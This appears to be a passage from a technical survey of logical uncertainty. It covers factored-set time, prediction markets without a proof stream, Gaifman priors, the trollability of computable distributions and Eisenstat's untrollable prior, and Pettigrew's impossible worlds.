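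Composition can also fail when no sentence has a probability of one half. The sentence "this digit is a 7" costs about 10 cents, and the sentences about the two digits are independent. The sentence "exactly one of them is a 7" costs 18 cents and depends on both, so it comes last by the proof above. But the sentence "the last digit of their sum is a 7" also costs about 10 cents, and it is independent of each sentence about a single digit. The sum sentence and the two single-digit sentences are therefore independent in pairs, but not all together, because if the sum ends in 7 and the second digit is a 7, the first digit must be 0. The underlying cause is that all 100 pairs of digits are equally likely.

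Garrabrant suggested to Filan that one might add symmetries to a factored set. For strings of five bits, a rule that any two positions can be exchanged would allow only distributions in which all the bits have the same bias. A rule that exchanges 0 and 1 would make a bit fair. He had not worked this out and expected to lose the fundamental theorem, at least in its simple form. The noisy line illustrates why. If a symmetry makes V fair, X and Y are independent in every permitted distribution, although their histories share the factor X. Symmetries could make the fair case consistent in this way, but they would not determine the order, because the pairs A and B, A and C, and B and C could all serve as symmetric factors.

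### Which day's prices?

Even if someone solved the problem of equal probabilities, the method would still need prices to work with. Limiting prices would not work, because they are $0 or $1 for every sentence that the theory settles. A question whose answer is certain is independent of everything, including itself, so its history is empty. With limiting prices, all decidable facts would therefore belong to the same moment.

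The prices must therefore come from a day before the market has settled the facts in question. On day 500 both digits of pi may be uncertain, but by day 50,000 the market may have settled one of them, which then drops out of the order. The agents in Omega's bargain had the same problem of choosing a day. The derivation would be circular as an explanation of the time that logical induction assumes.

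The circularity may be less serious than it looks. An order inferred from a price list doesn't depend on the number attached to the list, so renumbering the days wouldn't change it. Similarly, scientists use clocks to collect the data from which they infer causes, but the causes don't depend on the clocks. If the inferred order stayed the same from some day until the market settled the facts, one could use the days to infer the order and then discard them. But nobody has proved that the order would be this stable.

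One could also take a thousand pairs of digits already calculated and count how often one kind of fact occurs with another, instead of using prices. Garrabrant told Filan that his method of inference makes most sense for an experiment that one can repeat many times, and a list of similar sentences is the closest equivalent in mathematics. Somebody still has to decide which sentences count as repetitions of the same experiment, and the digits would be just as evenly distributed as before.

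Another difficulty is that the set of possibilities also changes from day to day, since the natural candidates are the worlds still plausible on a given day. If the deductive process has output nothing about A and B, there are four combinations of truth values, and A and B can be the factors. Once it outputs "A or B", three combinations remain. Because three is prime, the only factorization has a single factor, the question "which combination is it?", so A and B now have the same history. A larger hidden set of possibilities could lie behind the three, but this would require a way to specify those possibilities.

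### Work since 2021

*Factored space models* reformulated the theory in 2024 and gave a simpler proof of the fundamental theorem. Sam Eisenstat contributed early ideas and examples. The paper deals with ordinary random variables, with applications such as relating the temperature of a gas to the motion of its particles. It allows only finitely many factors, each with finitely many values, whereas a logical inductor assigns probabilities to infinitely many sentences.

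Infinite sets cause two problems, which Garrabrant explained to Filan using infinite strings of independent bits. First, some questions have no smallest set of factors. To find out whether a string contains only finitely many 1s, one can ignore the first million bits, or any other finite number of them, but not all of them. Second, the fundamental theorem fails. "Is every bit 0?" and "Is every bit 1?" both depend on all the bits, so they shouldn't count as orthogonal. But whatever the probabilities of the individual bits, the answer "yes" to at least one of these questions has probability zero, which makes them independent.

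*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024; revised April 2025) solves both problems for ordinary probability. Mayer starts from a reference distribution and considers only distributions that give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under the reference. If the reference treats the bits as fair coins, the event that all of them are 0 has probability zero under every distribution considered, so it can be ignored. With this restriction, he defines histories for any number of factors and proves the fundamental theorem for them. He also uses the result to infer the direction of causation in a toy example. For logical facts, the reference distribution would itself need explaining, since it has to make the factors independent before anyone has inferred which facts the factors are.

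It is also unclear whether an algorithm can always decide if a given collection of orthogonality facts implies that X comes before Y. Garrabrant left this question open in 2021. Infinitely many factored sets may fit the facts, and he knew of no limit on how large a set one would have to check. *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (2024) proves that no algorithm can solve the related problem of deciding whether two causal graphs together imply a given conditional independence. This doesn't settle Garrabrant's question, because orthogonality obeys composition, unlike probabilistic independence.

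Fair bits also remain awkward for causal graphs. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) reports simulations with independent fair bits, a later bit that records whether they differ, and another that is a noisy copy. From 10,000 observations, the method under test returned 4.82 candidate graphs on average. When the researchers specified which variables came first, the average fell to 1.00. Knowing the order greatly helped in finding the causes, but the researchers had to supply it.

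None of this work is a theory of logical uncertainty, because it doesn't assign probabilities to unproved sentences or explain how to improve those probabilities with further thought. Factored sets define "earlier" without a clock or day number, but to apply that definition to logical facts, someone must first supply the factors, or probabilities from which to infer the factors.

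## Prediction markets without a fixed source of proofs

An order inferred from a logical inductor's prices depends on which theorems the deductive process has released, and someone has to choose that process. Several authors have proposed markets without a deductive process, some because they doubt that a market should assume classical logic, and others because they doubt that proof in a chosen theory should decide which bets pay. None of these proposals answers Garrabrant's objection about time, and all of them still involve trading or choosing in a sequence.

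Logical induction uses the day number to index theorems, limit computing time, order prices, number sentences and mark when holdings count. The proposals differ in how many of these five uses they keep.

### A market without end

One argument on a forum is that logical induction combines two ideas. The important one is a market that runs forever, in which goods can take any length of time to pay out and every computable strategy takes part. The other is labeling the goods with sentences and letting a proof system govern how they relate. According to this argument, the labels are misleading because they make a price look like the probability that a sentence is true, when it is closer to the probability that the proof system will eventually prove the sentence, or that the sentence is true in a random model of the theory.

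A logical inductor's price for a sentence is better compared to the chance that the sentence is true in a random model than to the chance that it will be proved. If prices measured the chance of a proof, the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" would fall to zero instead of settling at a positive value.

Studying the two ideas separately could show how much of the prices' accuracy comes from trading and how much from the proofs. It wouldn't remove the days, because a market that runs forever has an endless sequence of them. If such a market is the core of logical induction, Garrabrant's objection applies to it and not to the logical labels.

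### Reading a logic off safe trades

In *Market Logic I*, Demski similarly complains that logical induction arrives at classical probability only because it assumes classical logic. An early draft of the theory built in that assumption with a rule that let traders exchange a share of S and a share of "not S" for $1. If S costs 50 cents and "not S" costs 45, a trader can buy one share of each for 95 cents and exchange them for $1. Such trades push the two prices towards a total of $1. But someone who doubts that every sentence is either true or false has no reason to accept the exchange rule.

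Demski therefore sketches a market in arbitrary goods, not just sentences, each priced between $0 and $1. There are n goods on day n, and a new trader arrives that day with 1/2<sup>n+1</sup> dollars, so the total money brought in stays below $1 however many traders come. A market maker predicts each day's orders and sets prices at which it takes no risk.

Suppose Alice wants to spend 70 cents on a good and Bob wants to stake 30 cents against it. The market maker sets the price at 70 cents. Alice buys one share, and Bob sells one he doesn't own. The 70 cents from his sale and his own 30 cents make up the $1 he must keep in reserve in case the price rises to $1. If the price falls to 50 cents, Alice loses 20 cents and Bob gains 20, so the market maker's position is unchanged.

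A trader's wealth is its cash plus the value of its holdings at the current day's prices, so this market doesn't need plausible worlds or theorems to rule them out. But its prices are less closely tied to the truth. If prices never changed, every trader's wealth would stay the same, and nobody could profit from correcting the prices, however wrong they were. In logical induction, by contrast, an efficient trader can exploit any constant prices.

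To find the logic of this market, Demski looks for trades that can never lose money, whatever the prices. A certificate that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow always pays at least as much as one that pays $1 only if it rains tomorrow after a cloudy morning, so trading the second for the first is always safe. The safe direction of trade matches the direction of implication, since "rain and cloud" implies "rain".

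*Market Logic II* applies this to contracts made from other goods. A dollar corresponds to "true" and a worthless contract to "false". Someone who bets against G sets aside $1 and owes G. The resulting position, $1 − G, corresponds to "not G". Negating twice gives G again. "And" and "or" each have two versions, shown here for a good G that costs 60 cents, so "not G" costs 40 cents.

| Contract | Payment | Value |
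|---|---|---|
| G or not G (weak) | The larger of the two prices | 60 cents |
| G or not G (strong) | The sum of the prices, up to $1 | $1 |
| G and not G (weak) | The smaller of the two prices | 40 cents |
| G and not G (strong) | The sum of the prices minus $1, but never below zero | Nothing |

The classical law that "G or not G" is always true holds only for the strong "or". The market's logic closely resembles Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. *Infinitesimally False*, which Demski co-wrote, explains that Łukasiewicz logic suits vague statements. People may be unable to say whether a box is small, but if box B is smaller than box A, then "if A is small, B is small" is completely true. Demski therefore calls the market's logic a logic of vagueness, for informal ideas that nobody has yet made precise. He has not worked out when the market would come to treat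 a good as simply true or false, and a theory of mathematical sentences would need to include this.

The "and" and "or" contracts depend only on current prices, but Demski also allows contracts that mention days, such as a bet that G will cost at least 7 cents on day 4. He believes the logical operations can approximate every contract he considers. This can't be right for bets on past prices, because two markets that had different prices on day 4 can have the same prices today.

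This market still uses the day number to order prices, label goods as they arrive and mark when to count the traders' wealth. Demski sets no particular limit on computing time and makes a stream of theorems optional. But he describes the construction as incomplete, and no one has yet proved what its prices would achieve.

### Evidence as a very rich trader

Demski does allow facts to enter the market from outside, by fixing the price of a good forever once its value is known. He argues that this needs no special rule, because a rich enough trader would have the same effect. Suppose a proof of S appears, and a trader with unlimited money offers $1 for every share of S from then on. Anyone who bought a share at 30 cents can sell it for $1, as if S had paid out. If a disproof appears instead, the trader offers unlimited shares at any price above zero, so existing shares become worthless.

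Demski uses "judgement" to cover both predictions and evidence. When Alice buys a share at 30 cents, she is predicting that its price will rise, and her purchase is also evidence that someone who bought at 20 cents was right. Weaker evidence also counts as judgement. For instance, a trader might favour sentences with simple descriptions and spend its money keeping their prices at 5 cents or more.

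A trader that buys theorems can safely have unlimited money, because it never reverses its bets. It only moves money from those who bet against a theorem to those who bet on it. A trader that keeps the prices of simple sentences from falling below 5 cents is also harmless on its own. But the two can't both have unlimited money. If the theory refuted a simple sentence, the first trader would sell it without limit while the second bought it without limit at 5 cents.

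This makes a proof one kind of evidence among others, but somebody still has to choose the day on which the rich trader starts buying each theorem. The set of theorems it has started buying by day n only grows, just like D<sub>n</sub>.

### Proofs supplied by the traders

*Market Logic I* also reports that Sam Eisenstat has an unpublished version of logical induction based on intuitionistic logic. In this logic, proving "A or B" requires a proof of A or a proof of B, so "A or not A" is not automatically true. In his version, the prices of a sentence S and its negation need not add up to $1. Conditional on "S or not S", the prices become classical probabilities. Demski mentions no change to the trading days.

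*Logical Share Splitting* gives a practical reason for using intuitionistic logic in an exchange for mathematical bets. Traders there may swap a share of A and a share of B for a share of "A and B" and a share of "A or B". Suppose a sponsor who wants an open question A settled pays the exchange to issue shares in both A and "not A". Under classical logic, a trader who gets one of each can swap them for a worthless share of "A and not A" and a share of "A or not A", which is worth $1, so the sponsor's money is spent without anyone proving anything. Under intuitionistic logic, "A or not A" pays only once somebody proves A or "not A".

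The traders supply the proofs, and the exchange checks them. Suppose Alice can prove A, Bob can prove that A implies B, and a share of B costs 80 cents. Bob buys a share of B and uses his proof to swap it for a share of A at the exchange. He sells that share to Alice for 90 cents, and she submits her proof of A and collects $1. Each gains 10 cents, and Alice doesn't need to know about B.

Traders in this market submit proofs when they find it profitable, which is less arbitrary than a schedule chosen in advance. The exchange needs only a sequence of transactions, with no numbered days and no limit on anyone's computing time. But it also has no criterion for good prices and no theorems about them, which are the parts of logical induction that use the day number most.

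One forum discussion connects this kind of market with time. A participant suggested that if traders could produce shares in true sentences from their own proofs, logical induction might do without the deductive process and split into many local markets. Traders who bought in one market and sold in another would keep prices close together. Another participant related this to "the problem of synchronous time in logical induction", presumably meaning that all traders in a logical inductor see the same price list on the same day.

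Local markets might need only an order among trades that affect one another, like the partial order of computing steps in a network. The theory would then assume less about time. However, the argument that prices would stay close across markets applies only after traders have exploited the differences between them, and the participants had not worked out a full construction.

### A game between a verifier and a falsifier

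Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object to relying on a formal theory to settle bets. They want an account of why anyone should trust such theories, and think the reason should be that the theories make money on the market.

Ordinary prediction markets can handle some claims with no closing date. A ticket on "Bob will die" pays $1 when he dies. A ticket on "Bob is immortal" can pay $1 immediately, which the holder must return if Bob dies. But no single observation confirms or refutes a claim like "for every number there is a larger prime".

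Checking only the numbers up to t on day t is not a reliable way to approximate such claims. For example, "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it passes the check every day, because t is at least as large as every number up to t. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable scheme of payments converges to the right value for every arithmetical sentence.

Their alternative adapts a game from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A Verifier defends a sentence, such as "for every x there is a y such that y is prime and larger than x", and a Falsifier attacks it. The Falsifier chooses a finite set of numbers for each "for every x", and the Verifier chooses a finite set for each "there is a y". After the last choice, a calculation determines who wins $1.

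1. The Falsifier chooses 10 and 1,000 as values of x. The sentence becomes "there is a prime above 10, and there is a prime above 1,000".
2. The Verifier answers with 11 for the first part, and with both 1,007 and 1,009 for the other.
3. The remaining claim is "11 is a prime above 10, and 1,007 or 1,009 is a prime above 1,000".
4. Although 1,007 is 19 × 53, 1,009 is prime. The claim is true, and the Verifier wins.

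A program that searches upwards for the next prime always wins as the Verifier. If the sentence kept selling at 60 cents, a trader with this program could buy shares, play the game and gain 40 cents each time. The price must therefore approach $1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove the same for every sentence where some program playing the Verifier beats every program playing the Falsifier.

A sentence can be true even if no program reliably wins as its Verifier. One such sentence is "for every program x there is a number y such that, if x ever stops, it stops within y steps". A program that always found a suitable y would solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can do. No program reliably wins as the Falsifier either, because for any finite set of programs it names, some Verifier has large enough numbers built in to win. The price converges, but the theorem doesn't determine its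 limit. Peano arithmetic proves this sentence, so a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic must eventually price it near $1.

This market receives basic facts instead of theorems. These are facts that a calculation or observation can settle, such as whether 1,009 is prime, so people who disagree about axioms could use the same ones. But the facts still arrive on numbered days, and the day number also orders the prices, limits the traders to polynomial time and determines when each trader joins. Each day, the market counts a trader's cash but not the possible value of unsettled shares. Only the pairing of sentence n with day n disappears, because the theorems about this market concern each sentence's limiting price and don't guarantee that any price is right by a given day.

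### Choices instead of prices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar test to an agent that faces a sequence of decision problems. On each problem, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Competing hypotheses each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two requirements:

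- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by taking the recommended option. As these rejections continue, the total reward from the tests minus the total promised must fall without limit.

Suppose problem t offers a choice between a sure payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the 2<sup>t</sup>-th binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing otherwise. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6 is always accurate, so the agent can estimate less than 0.6 only finitely many times. The agent's average reward must then reach 0.6. If it can't predict the digits, the bet pays only 0.5 on average, so it has to take the sure payment almost every time. If the sure payment were 0.4, a hypothesis that recommended the bet and promised 0.49 would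 exceed its promise in tests, and the agent would have to learn to bet.

An auction among the hypotheses produces such an agent. Each can bid up to its wealth, and the highest bidder determines the choice, pays the reward it promised and collects the actual one. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money. To give them further chances, the auction pays hypothesis number i an allowance, for example 1/(ni<sup>2</sup>) on problem n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but slowly. The first hypothesis gets about 14.4 over a million problems.

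The theory also covers problems that logical omniscience makes contradictory. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and nothing otherwise. Whichever option the agent takes pays less than the other, so the agent can't both know the two values and take the better option. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this contradiction by defining rewards only for the options the agent takes. A promise of 0.5 for the first option always holds, so the agent learns to take that option almost every time.

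Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, unlike the agents based on logical inductors that Demski described. But cooperation is only one of the outcomes the theorem allows. The agents can settle close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee by itself.

This setting has no stream of theorems, but the problem number otherwise serves the same purposes as the day number in logical induction. It orders the choices, limits the hypotheses' computing time, identifies the problems and marks when to compare promised rewards with actual ones. The problems are ordered in time in a more ordinary sense than the days of logical induction, because the agent receives the reward for one problem before it faces the next.

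The numbering of the problems matters because the limit on overestimation applies to the average. Suppose problems 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on offer a choice between 0.6 and 0. Under the definitions, an agent could estimate 1 and choose 0 on every one of them. No hypothesis can promise more than 1, so the agent need not test any hypothesis on these problems. Only 19 of the first million problems are affected, so the mistakes add at most 0.000019 to the average overestimate, and this figure shrinks towards zero as the number of problems grows. If the agent does well on the other problems, it meets both requirements while making the same mistake forever. By contrast, a logical inductor could not keep underpricing theorems by 60 cents on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because a trader active only on those days would exploit it.

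## Fixed probability distributions updated on proofs

Markets and agents that learn from a sequence of trials need to number the trials. A reasoner could instead start with one probability distribution over all sentences and condition it on each theorem once it is proved. Bayes' theorem would then determine every later belief, and the definition would not refer to days. Most work on this idea predates logical induction, and none of it is a reply to Garrabrant's objection, but the idea is the most direct way to test whether a theory of logical uncertainty needs a notion of time.

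### Coherent distributions and general laws

A distribution P over sentences is coherent with a theory if it obeys the laws of probability and gives every theorem probability 1, as the limiting prices of a logical inductor do.

Coherence says little about general laws. A law implies each of its cases, so it can't be more probable than any number of them together, but it can be much less probable. Gaifman proposed a stronger condition for statements about all numbers:

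$$P(\text{for all } x,\ \varphi(x)) \;=\; \lim_{n \to \infty} P\bigl(\varphi(0) \text{ and } \varphi(1) \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } \varphi(n)\bigr).$$

This condition lets a reasoner learn laws from examples. Once the first n cases have turned out true, the law's probability is its original probability divided by the original probability that all n cases are true. Suppose the law starts at 10%. If the joint probability of the first n cases is 12.5%, confirming them raises the law's probability to 80%. As n grows and the joint probability approaches 10%, the law's probability approaches 100%. If the joint probability instead levelled off at 20%, confirming more cases could never raise the law's probability above 50%.

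In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and colleagues look for starting distributions that meet Gaifman's condition and are not dogmatic (don't rule out possible hypotheses in advance). Their logic can describe functions as well as objects, so they state the condition in terms of the probability that two functions agree on larger and larger finite sets of inputs. They prove that this is equivalent to the version for general laws. Given probabilities for particular sentences, they then choose the distribution that fits those probabilities and differs least from the starting one.

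### Building a theory at random

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, describes a simpler starting distribution, which comes from a process that builds a theory at random:

1. Draw a sentence from a random grammar.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with those already kept, and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of A is the probability that the process eventually keeps A. A logical truth never contradicts anything, so the process keeps it with probability 1. If A implies B, once the process has kept A it can never keep a sentence that contradicts B, so it eventually draws and keeps B too. So P(A) is never greater than P(B), as the laws of probability require.

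No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because no general method detects every inconsistency. Demski approximates it by building many random theories and stopping each one when it contains either A or "not A". The program spends a limited time t looking for contradictions after each new sentence, and removes the sentence if it finds one. As t increases from one theory to the next, the proportion of theories containing A approaches P(A). If A is a theorem whose proof is too long to find in time t, the program treats it like any other uncertain sentence. Each value of t marks a stage in approximating the exact distribution, which itself has no stages.

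Demski admits that the distribution does not become certain of a law as it learns more cases, so it lacks the benefit of Gaifman's condition. The process that defines it also adds only one sentence at a time, while Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms because it states the principle of induction separately for each property. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a modified version in which the process draws random programs that print sentences, and adds everything a program prints if it is all consistent. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes the main advance as giving positive probability to such infinite lists of axioms.

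### No coherent distribution is computable

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of inductive reasoning to use a language rich enough for science and to assign probabilities that people could obtain. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these aims conflict as soon as the language includes arithmetic.

Gaifman's condition leaves no uncertainty about any sentence of arithmetic. Consider the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. For each particular number, this is a theorem and has probability 1, so Gaifman's condition gives the whole sentence probability 1 too. The same reasoning extends step by step to more complicated sentences, until every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic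 can define arithmetical truth, so no such formula can define these probabilities, and no program can compute them.

An older framework by Gaifman and Marc Snir avoids this problem by requiring only that the probabilities of simple statements about observations be definable. Mercier and colleagues object that such probabilities no longer cover the arithmetic that the language was meant to include. They also show that fixing the objects under discussion as the ordinary whole numbers already implies Gaifman's condition. They therefore drop both assumptions and require only coherence with what Peano arithmetic proves.

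One way to construct a coherent probability distribution is to go through all the sentences in some order, adding each one to the axioms unless the axioms and the sentences already added refute it. Giving probability 1 to everything in the resulting set and 0 to everything else is coherent, and so is a weighted average of several such assignments. These distributions are computable in the limit: a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches each probability, but it need never indicate how close the guesses are. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are another example, since a program can compute each day's prices.

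No program can calculate every probability in a coherent distribution to within 1/4. Such a program could tell theorems from refutable sentences, and logicians have proved that no program can do this, even if it may answer as it likes on undecidable sentences. No program can produce lower bounds that converge to the probabilities either, because a lower bound for "not A" gives an upper bound for A, and the program could run until the two bounds were close enough to give A's probability to within 1/4.

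Mercier and colleagues consider a distribution that is computable only in the limit useless in practice, because it has no guaranteed rate of convergence. A logical inductor's limiting prices have the same fault. The provability induction theorem makes its daily prices more useful, but gives no rate of convergence either. The paper leaves open whether some computable distribution could learn logical facts sensibly without knowing them all. One suggestion is to require only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B.

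### Steering beliefs with true theorems

A computable distribution must initially assign some theorems a probability below 1. One can require it to obey the laws of probability only as far as propositional logic can check, then condition it on further theorems as they are proved.

Suppose A has probability 1/2, and so do B, C and D, all independently of one another. Somebody then proves "A implies B". This rules out A without B, which had probability 1/4. A with B keeps its 1/4 and "not A" keeps its 1/2, so the new probability of A is

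$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/2} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Each further proof of this kind halves the odds on A. A proof of "A implies C" lowers the probability of A to 1/5, and a proof of "A implies D" then lowers it to 1/9.

A drop like this can be reasonable. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, which some people may doubt more once they learn that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. But B, C and D may themselves be theorems that the reasoner doesn't yet know. "A implies B" is then true whatever A is, so it provides no real evidence against A. If somebody later proves B, C and D, the probability of A returns to 1/2.

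Conditioning on a finite set of theorems therefore gives the same final result in any order. The beliefs along the way depend on which theorems come first, however, and the supply of misleading ones never runs out. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018), Demski gives a proof of this that he credits mainly to Garrabrant. It covers every computable distribution that respects propositional logic and gives no theorem probability zero. If A has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, somebody can push it as close to 0 or 1 as they like by revealing only theorems:

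1. Some theorem t has a probability of at most 1/2 given A. Otherwise, every theorem would be above 1/2 given A and every refutable sentence below it, and a program could use this difference to tell them apart.
2. Since t is a theorem, so is "A implies t". Conditioning on it removes at least half the probability of A and none of the probability of "not A", so the odds on A at least halve.
3. The new distribution meets the same requirements, so one can repeat the procedure. Twenty rounds take A from 1/2 to below one in a million.

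Applying the procedure to "not A" raises the probability of A instead. Someone could therefore alternate between applying it to A and to "not A", making the probability of an undecidable sentence swing back and forth forever. They could also drive a theorem's probability close to zero before anyone proves it.

Demski worries less about malicious people than about reasoners who mislead themselves, because the program that searches for proofs also determines the order in which it finds them. He had hoped that conditioning on "t is provable" instead of on t would help, but a similar argument works for many sentences. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he calls that model of limited reasoning "highly questionable".

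Being able to predict the order doesn't help either. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* considers someone who simply goes through all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and announces "A implies t" for each one. In the simpler case of conditioning on the theorems themselves, the odds on A after n announcements are

$$\frac{P(A \text{ and } t_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } t_n)}{P(\text{not } A)}.$$

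If this did not approach zero, the distribution would give a positive probability to all the theorems being true together. No computable distribution can do that, for the same reason that Solomonoff's M gives the complete extensions of Peano arithmetic probability zero.

The order in which the reasoner conditions on theorems makes no difference for any finite set, but it matters in the limit. A computable distribution gives all the theorems together probability zero, so the probability of A given all of them is 0 divided by 0. The value that the reasoner approaches, if there is one, depends on how quickly the joint probabilities of the theorems with A and with "not A" shrink as theorems are added. The limiting prices of a logical inductor avoid this problem, but only because they are not computable.

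### A prior that includes the order of proofs

Somebody at MIRI suggested to Demski that the trouble arises from ignoring where information comes from. If someone draws balls from a pit and shows them to you, your conclusions about the colours should depend on whether they draw at random or pick the red ones. Similarly, a reasoner could take into account how somebody selects the theorems.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a distribution, found by Sam Eisenstat, that does this. It uses Demski's random process from 2012, but requires only that each new sentence be propositionally consistent with the earlier ones, which a program can check. Eisenstat treats the resulting sequence as the order in which somebody announces the sentences. So when the nth announcement is "A implies B", the reasoner conditions on "the nth sentence in the sequence is 'A implies B'", not just on "A implies B".

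We can compare the two methods on the earlier example. Suppose that almost every draw produces A, B, C, D or one of their negations, all equally often, and that implications are very rare. After the announcement of "A implies B", four kinds of draw matter for A. Drawing A makes it true. Drawing "not A" or "not B" makes it false. Drawing B satisfies the implication, which returns A to 1/2. The new probability of A is therefore very close to

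$$\tfrac14 \left(1 + 0 + 0 + \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac38.$$

The same calculation gives the later values in the table.

| Latest announcement | P(A), conditioning on the implications alone | P(A) under Eisenstat's method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A implies B | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| A implies C | 20% | 29.2% |
| A implies D | 11.1% | 23.4% |

The probability still falls, but it can't fall below a fixed limit. Let q(A) be the probability of getting A on a single draw. Until the announcements settle A, A could always be the next sentence, so P(A) is never below q(A). Likewise, P(A) is never above 1 − q(not A). In the example these limits are about 12.5% and 87.5%, regardless of what is proved and in what order.

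Eisenstat also shows that the probabilities converge, and that their limits depend only on which sentences are eventually announced. Suppose the announcements never settle A. One can choose a large finite set of sentences containing A, such that the process is very likely to settle A before it draws any sentence outside the set that the announcements also never settle. Only finitely many logical relations can hold among the sentences in the set, so after some point the announcements reveal no new ones. From then on, the probability of A hardly changes, and any other order of the same announcements gives the same limit. If the announcements eventually include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limiting distribution is coherent with that theory.

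The distribution is computable and gives B probability 1 after updating on A and "A implies B", so it seems to answer at least part of the question that Mercier and colleagues leave open. But it protects some sentences much more than others. The values of q add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a q of 1% or more. For nearly all sentences, the limits are so close to 0 and 1 that they rule out very little. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* finds it unnatural to single out finitely many sentences when infinitely many are essentially alike, such as the cases in an argument by induction. *An Untrollable Mathematician* also proves nothing comparable to provability induction, so the distribution might give long lists of theorems poor probabilities until their proofs arrive.

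The distribution has an advantage over a logical inductor in the bargain where Omega asks for $100 because a digit of pi is even. It has a definite starting point, before anyone has announced anything, so an agent can choose a policy there without picking a day. But the probability at that point depends on the grammar that produces the random sentences. Suppose no other sentence could settle whether the digit is even. If the process draws "the digit is even" ten times as often as its negation, the starting probability that the digit is even is about 91%, and a policy of paying is worth about $818. If it draws the sentence more than a hundred times as often, the agent should refuse to pay.

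Eisenstat's method keeps order in the theory, since every update includes the position of an announcement. Unlike the days of logical induction, these positions don't restrict computing time. The choice of order has no effect on the reasoner's probabilities in the limit, but at any earlier stage they depend on what someone has chosen to announce.

### Worlds that a person has not ruled out

Philosophers reached a similar position in a different way. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Hacking observes that the usual theory requires people to compute a remote digit of pi before betting on it, even though the computation could cost more than the prize. He proposes judging a person's beliefs by the worlds that are possible as far as that person can tell, which may include logically impossible ones.

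Pettigrew develops this into rules for holding and changing beliefs. A person's probabilities must be a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds they have not ruled out. Suppose someone has opinions about three sentences A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B".

- If they have not noticed how C relates to the other two, all eight combinations of truth values are possible for them, and any three probabilities are acceptable.
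- Once they notice that C means "A or B", four combinations remain. C must then be at least as probable as A and as B, and at most as probable as the sum of the two.
- If they also learn that A and B are not both true, three combinations remain, and the probability of C must equal that sum.

To change their beliefs, they remove the excluded worlds and scale up the weights of the others. For example, suppose they know that C means "A or B" and give A, B and C probabilities of 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. The world where A and B are both true must then have a weight of 1/4 + 2/3 − 3/4 = 1/6. If they rule it out, the three probabilities become 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10.

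To update on some logical discoveries, a person must assign a probability to a sentence that states the discovery. Einstein's theory of gravity explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Because they were already certain of the irregularity, conditioning on it again could not make the theory more probable. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber proposes that confidence in the theory rose when people discovered that it implied the irregularity. Pettigrew points out that ruling out worlds where the theory is true and the irregularity absent would change nothing, because those worlds already have probability zero. The person must instead assign a separate probability to "the theory implies the irregularity".

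As a made-up example, suppose there is a 20% probability that the theory is true and has the implication, 10% that it is true and lacks it, 20% that it is false and has it, and 50% that it is false and lacks it. Learning that the implication holds raises the theory's probability from 30% to 50%. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's fail and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can solve the problem of old evidence.

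Dogramaci objects that rules like Pettigrew's might require nothing of anybody, because for any logical truth there could be someone who has not ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew answers that the rules still bind each person to what they have worked out. The rules can also require someone to think further, if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. For example, if correctly naming a distant digit of pi wins $1, a guess is worth 10 cents and knowing the digit is worth $1, so a person should compute the digit if doing so costs them less than 90 cents.

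Misleading implications lower a person's confidence just as before, even if the person has opinions about only finitely many sentences. But such a person has only finitely many worlds to rule out. As long as the worlds that finally remain have positive weight, the order in which the others were ruled out doesn't affect the final probabilities. The problem returns if the person keeps adding new sentences.

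In Pettigrew's account, a stage of knowledge is the set of worlds a person has not yet ruled out, and a later stage is a smaller set. This needs no numbers, and it explains what changed between two stages, as the growing sets of theorems do in logical induction. But Pettigrew leaves open how reasoning rules out a world, and so why it rules out one world before another. Two people who accept the same axioms may rule out different worlds first, and then neither person's stage is earlier than the other's.

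## Estimates that depend on arguments or computing budget

Pettigrew's stages of knowledge need no numbering, and two research programmes also estimate mathematical quantities without numbered days. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want an estimate to depend on the arguments someone has considered. Kosoy makes it depend on how hard the question is and how much computing time is available. Neither programme was a reply to Garrabrant's 2021 objection about time. ARC mainly hopes to understand neural networks, and Kosoy's paper appeared in 2016.

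### Independent until an argument shows otherwise

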